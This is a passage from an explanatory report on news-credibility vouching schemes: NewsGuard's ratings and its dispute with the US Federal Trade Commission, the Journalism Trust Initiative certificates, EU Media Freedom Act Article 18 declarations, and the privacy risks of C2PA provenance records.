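| Names the authors | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 57.5 | 47.5 |

NewsGuard calls any site below 60 unreliable, so both sites would get the same warning, "Proceed with Caution". Only ten points separate an honest site from a dishonest one, because the score combines evidence about r, the chance that a source is right, with evidence about how open the site is. A reader would learn more about r from the written assessment that accompanies each score.

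An analyst drafts that assessment, and a senior editor and the company's co-chief executives review it. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard tries to contact its owner before publishing, and it adds any relevant reply to the assessment. It also publishes outlets' complaints. By the company's count, more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

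### Who buys the scores

NewsGuard sells to industries including advertising, artificial intelligence, social platforms, news aggregators and defence, according to the site menu on its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*. Advertisers use its ratings to keep their adverts off unreliable sites. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that NewsGuard began offering the same data to AI companies in February 2023. Microsoft built the ratings into Search Coach, a search tool for students.

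NewsGuard also runs a chatbot, which answers only from about 12,000 sources that its journalists have rated as generally reliable. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard shares revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites. An outlet with a low rating therefore loses both readers and income, and NewsGuard has become a business partner of outlets it judges.

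Small sites are more likely to go unrated because NewsGuard concentrates on the sites with the most readers. Microsoft tells teachers that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad. People using the browser extension can still click on unrated sites, but people who ask the chatbot will never come across them.

### The charge of political bias

American conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of favouring the left. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, found that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium complains that Chinese propaganda outscored many American news sources.

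NewsGuard replies that its criteria concern journalistic practice, that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections, and that outlets across the political spectrum score highly. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* suggests that low scores among partisan sites arise because the smaller ones tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard rewards. It also reports that NewsGuard's ratings agree with those of other fact-checking organisations.

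A gap between averages doesn't prove bias, because one group of outlets may really be less accurate or less open. A state outlet could also outscore an independent one by earning more points for openness, even if the raters have no sympathy for its politics. But the reply about corrections covers only part of the score. Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a site publishes corrections, labels adverts, and names its owners, editors and authors, which together earn 37.5 points. The other 62.5 depend on judgements such as which falsehoods are significant, and political sympathies could influence those. Agreement with other raters doesn't rule this out, since professional fact-checkers may share the same sympathies.

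### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

On 20 May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records of its ratings, methods and communications. It also demanded the names of everyone NewsGuard had employed, and every outlet it had rated, since 2018. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it issued the order, had written on X six months earlier that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) attributes the order to the low score NewsGuard gave Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster.

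NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued on 6 February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for speech protected by the First Amendment. By then the FTC had also approved a merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

On 16 April the FTC dropped its demand for records. It told the court it no longer needed them because it had reached a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars those groups from steering clients' money according to news outlets' accuracy or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless a client explicitly asks. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made the harm worse.

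The judge refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. In the latest reported step, a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

A year earlier, the same appeals court had voted 2–1 to keep in place an order that stopped the FTC from investigating Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, over similar alleged boycotts (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). The lower court in that case had found that the investigation probably violated the First Amendment. The two rulings don't conflict, because the NewsGuard ruling was based on harm and left the constitutional question open.

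The FTC's concern about advertising agencies is reasonable. If an agency applies a list by default, a news site can lose most of its advertising although no advertiser decided against it, and making clients ask for the list gives the decision back to them. But the restriction singles out judgements about accuracy and journalistic standards, and the FTC's chair had already publicly attacked the company that sells them. A regulator worried only about collusion could have banned agencies from coordinating their use of any list.

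### The Journalism Trust Initiative

The second scheme, the Journalism Trust Initiative, separates the people who write the rules from the people who apply them. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation in Paris, proposed it, and 130 experts from journalism, regulation, advertising and technology drew up its standard. The European Committee for Standardisation published the standard in December 2019.

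An outlet starts by assessing itself. If the Harbour Courier wanted to take part, it would answer questions based on the standard's 130 criteria and publish the answers in a transparency report. The Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ* estimates that the questionnaire takes a couple of hours, or up to a few weeks if the outlet gathers evidence and reviews its policies properly. The Courier could stop there or hire an accredited audit firm. If it passed, it would get a two-year certificate, and the firm would check on it again during that time.

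The standard covers the newsroom's rules and finances. The Courier would have to name its owners, rank its sources of revenue by size, explain how it corrects mistakes, and label anything that software generated. The certificate resembles the water laboratory's accreditation in the first section because auditors do not judge individual articles, and a newsroom with excellent procedures can still publish a false story.

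More than 2,600 outlets use the standard, but auditors have probably examined fewer, since the audit is optional. The outlet pays for its audit, sometimes with help from donors. The price depends largely on the outlet's size, and the initiative doesn't publish it.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the institutions they audit pay them, because a strict firm may lose customers to a lenient one. Accreditation limits this, but the published report helps more, because a rival or a reader can compare the Courier's answers with what it does.

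The initiative hopes that search engines and social networks will use its certificates to rank news, and advertisers to place adverts. Its FAQ lists these as possible uses and names no platform that has adopted them. The FAQ also overstates the certificate's legal effect. According to the FAQ, the European Media Freedom Act prevents large platforms from taking down a certified outlet's content without notice. That protection depends on a declaration, which a certificate can only help to support.

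### Declaring yourself a news outlet

Article 18 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) has applied since August 2025 to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before removing a news outlet's content for breaking the platform's own rules, such a platform must tell the outlet why and allow 24 hours for a reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). Platforms can still remove illegal content at once.

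To qualify, an outlet must declare that:

- it is a media service provider and discloses who owns it;
- it is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties and foreign states;
- it answers to a media regulator, or follows a widely recognised code such as a press council's;
- it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review.

An outlet making a declaration also has to give its legal name and contact details, and those of its regulator or press council. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommends a simple tick-box form. Outlets may attach evidence, but a platform shouldn't reject a declaration for lack of it.

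#### Who checks

EU DisinfoLab's *Why a "media exemption" in the AVMSD should be avoided* (2026), which opposes a similar privilege in another EU media law, argues that little stops illegitimate outlets from declaring themselves and that platforms have no incentive to check. The European Commission had rejected a proposal to send every declaration to the national regulator automatically.

The guidelines partly address this. Platforms should publish the declarations so that regulators, fact-checkers and rival outlets can look for false ones. If a platform can't tell whether an outlet answers to a regulator or press council, or if a fact-checking group reports a false declaration, the platform should check with the regulator or press council.

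Editorial independence is the weak point, because platforms are required to ask, unprompted, only about the outlet's regulator or press council. If a government secretly controls a television station, the national regulator can truthfully confirm that it oversees the station, and nobody has to test the station's claim of independence unless someone else complains. An impostor who submitted a declaration in the Courier's name might also pass, because the Courier really is on the press council's list.

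Brussels Signal's *EU mulls censorship protection for approved media outlets* (2023) quoted the European Parliament's chief negotiator, Sabine Verheyen, who expected the rules to exclude Russian and Chinese propaganda. That is most plausible for outlets the EU has already sanctioned, because platforms can look them up. Excluding others depends largely on who notices them. An outlet admitted by mistake gains only a day's delay, but that can be long enough for a false story, since the Bavarian figures on Doppelganger showed that even its popular articles lost their readers within 24 hours.

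#### Who is left out

The opposite complaint is that the law favours established outlets. The civil liberties group Liberties told the Commission that in many southern and eastern EU countries, press councils and similar bodies don't exist or don't work. An honest website there might have no regulator or press council to name. The European Magazine Media Association feared that such publications would in practice have to buy a certificate to enjoy their rights, and that platforms would favour one certificate over the others.

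The final guidelines confirm that either a regulator or a recognised code is enough, and that a platform can't reject an outlet because it dislikes the content. They also acknowledge that press councils are uneven across Europe, but propose only that European regulators encourage better ones. They do not include the clear statement Liberties had asked for, that a missing press council could not disqualify anyone.

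#### Six months of forms

Supporters answer that the alternative is to let the platforms alone decide. The press freedom group ECPMF sees the declaration as protection from arbitrary removals and from "shadow-banning", in which a platform hides posts without saying so. It argues that the EU's general law on platforms has no equivalent safeguards for the media. In April 2026 Europe's media regulators, who meet as the Media Board (2026), also welcomed the guidelines.

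So far, outlets have struggled mostly with the forms. *Lost and found* (Bergmann, 2026), written for the European Broadcasting Union, describes how platforms handled declarations in March 2026. Meta let outlets declare all their accounts at once by ticking boxes, while YouTube wanted a separate declaration for each account. TikTok asked for a Word document by email, X used a Google form that required a Google account, and LinkedIn accepted an email. Snapchat and Apple's and Google's app stores offered no way to declare. Many outlets could not find the forms through a search.

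This account comes from a group that campaigns for broadcasters, and it covers how outlets apply, not what happens when a platform later wants to remove something. The account is consistent with EU DisinfoLab's view that platforms put little effort into the scheme. A platform that won't build a proper application form is unlikely to investigate the outlets that apply.

Some platforms may pay another company to help them decide. NewsGuard sells large platforms a service that helps them determine which accounts count as media under the law. A company that rates news outlets under its own scheme can therefore also play a role in the legal one. Under the guidelines, however, the platform should decide only on the points in the declaration, so a low NewsGuard score alone would not justify a rejection.

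### Does vouching concentrate power?

The general argument is that if readers rely more on vouching, a few gatekeepers will end up deciding who counts as believable, newcomers will have to pay to satisfy them, governments will know whom to pressure, and one gatekeeper's mistake will affect readers everywhere. The three schemes differ enough to test each part of this argument.

| | NewsGuard | Journalism Trust Initiative | Article 18 |
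|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | NewsGuard | The outlet | The outlet |
| Who decides | NewsGuard's editors | An audit firm | The platform, sometimes after asking a regulator or press council |
| What it examines | Content and openness | Procedures and openness | Legal status, independence and oversight |
| What a rejected outlet can do | Reply, and have its complaint published | Fix the problem and try again | Obtain reasons and use the remedies in the law |

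#### Few gatekeepers

Anyone can publish a list of reliable outlets, and several organisations do, but a small number of companies decide which lists are used. Four browser makers keep the main root lists for web certificates, a few platforms carry most of the news that people see on social media, and the FTC needed agreements with only four advertising groups to limit NewsGuard's market. A reader who prefers a different list usually can't apply it, because the platform or agency has already chosen one.

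Competing lists therefore help most where users can choose between them. Bluesky's protocol allows this in principle, since another app can trust different verifiers. Article 18 instead obliges platforms to accept outlets on legal grounds, whatever private list they prefer.

#### Costs of entry

Audits, certificates and staff time are cheaper per reader for a large publisher than for a small one. Public criteria reduce the small publisher's disadvantage because some of them cost almost nothing to meet. The volunteers' site in the earlier example could add a page that names its owner, editor and writers. That would raise its score from 57.5 ("unreliable") to 75 ("Generally Credible") without any change to its reporting.

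A dishonest site can just as easily add the same page. Repeating the page across a hundred sites is free, whereas an audit would require a fee. Meeting criteria this cheap shows good faith only if somebody checks that the people named on the page exist.

#### Pressure

The NewsGuard dispute is the best evidence for this step. No court has found that NewsGuard's ratings broke the law, and the FTC restricted its customers without having to change any scores. Going to court is an option only for an organisation that can afford years of litigation, and NewsGuard has not yet won an injunction.

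The other schemes have different weaknesses. Pressuring one audit firm would do little to undermine the Journalism Trust Initiative, since outlets could go to another firm. But a government that controls its national regulator could get a friendly outlet confirmed under Article 18. The IPTC's register is less exposed to pressure because it doesn't judge journalism.

#### Errors that spread

Suppose a rater wrongly fails 5% of honest outlets. If every advertiser and platform uses that rater, an honest outlet has a 5% chance of losing all of them. If they divide evenly among three such raters whose mistakes are independent, the outlet still loses 5% of them on average, but its chance of losing all of them falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000, while its chance of losing at least a third rises to about 14%. Competition among raters therefore makes an honest outlet more likely to lose some advertisers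 and platforms, but much less likely to lose them all.

This holds only if the mistakes are independent. NewsGuard agrees closely with other raters, which counts in favour of its accuracy but also suggests that when one rater makes a mistake, the others might make it too.

Appeals can catch some errors, but they are the weakest part of NewsGuard's arrangements. NewsGuard hears outlets' complaints and publishes their objections, which is more than many private lists do, but the same people who set the scores also hear the complaints. If an AI company has already used an old score to choose its training data, a later correction may not affect the model.

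### People nobody vouches for

All three schemes assess outlets, so they do little for people who work outside one. The guidelines on Article 18 count freelancers as media if journalism is their profession, but freelancers must still point to a regulator or a recognised code. The Journalism Trust Initiative accepts one-person outlets, but they must pay for an audit to get a certificate. Independent researchers have much the same problem at arXiv when they look for an endorser.

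A witness can rely on a newsroom's credibility in place of her own. Under the Journalism Trust Initiative standard, an outlet must check material from the public as carefully as its own, and it must have guidelines on when it grants anonymity to sources. If the Courier publishes an unnamed nurse's account of deaths at a hospital, readers can judge the Courier even though they can't judge her. This works only if an editor answers her email, believes her and is willing to risk publishing.

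The schemes differ in how they treat outlets that need secrecy. Under NewsGuard, a highly professional site that hides its reporters' names for their safety will score 95 instead of 100, which NewsGuard calls a weakness of its system. A site that also had to hide its owner and editor could still score 82.5. The Journalism Trust Initiative lets an outlet withhold details that would endanger people, provided it explains why as far as it can. Article 18 requires a legal name and disclosed ownership, so an exiled newsroom that must conceal both could not honestly declare that it meets the requirements.

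#### Names inside the file

Signed provenance records can also identify people who never meant to be identified. In August 2026, Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, quoted from a report on C2PA and privacy by the human rights group WITNESS. In the report's main example, a documentary maker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, using the identity extension that CAWG designed for C2PA. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad. She means to send it anonymously, but the file contains her name.

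The example is invented, and the identity extension is optional. The danger comes from the default setting, which software makers could change so that a file includes a name only when its author asks for it. The IPTC's advice to strip old records before publication would protect her from the public, but not from anyone who intercepted the file on its way to the newsroom.

WITNESS describes a government that collects the records of an activist photographer's published work over several months. Each record contains only a place, a time or a device identifier, but together they can show where the photographer goes, even with the name removed.

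WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. The C2PA specification would not have to change, because it already permits compulsory identity statements, which some legitimate uses need. A well-meaning regulator could have much the same effect by making credentials mandatory without understanding what they can contain. The filmmaker would then have to either put her name on the clip or send it without a credential to an audience that had learned to distrust such files.
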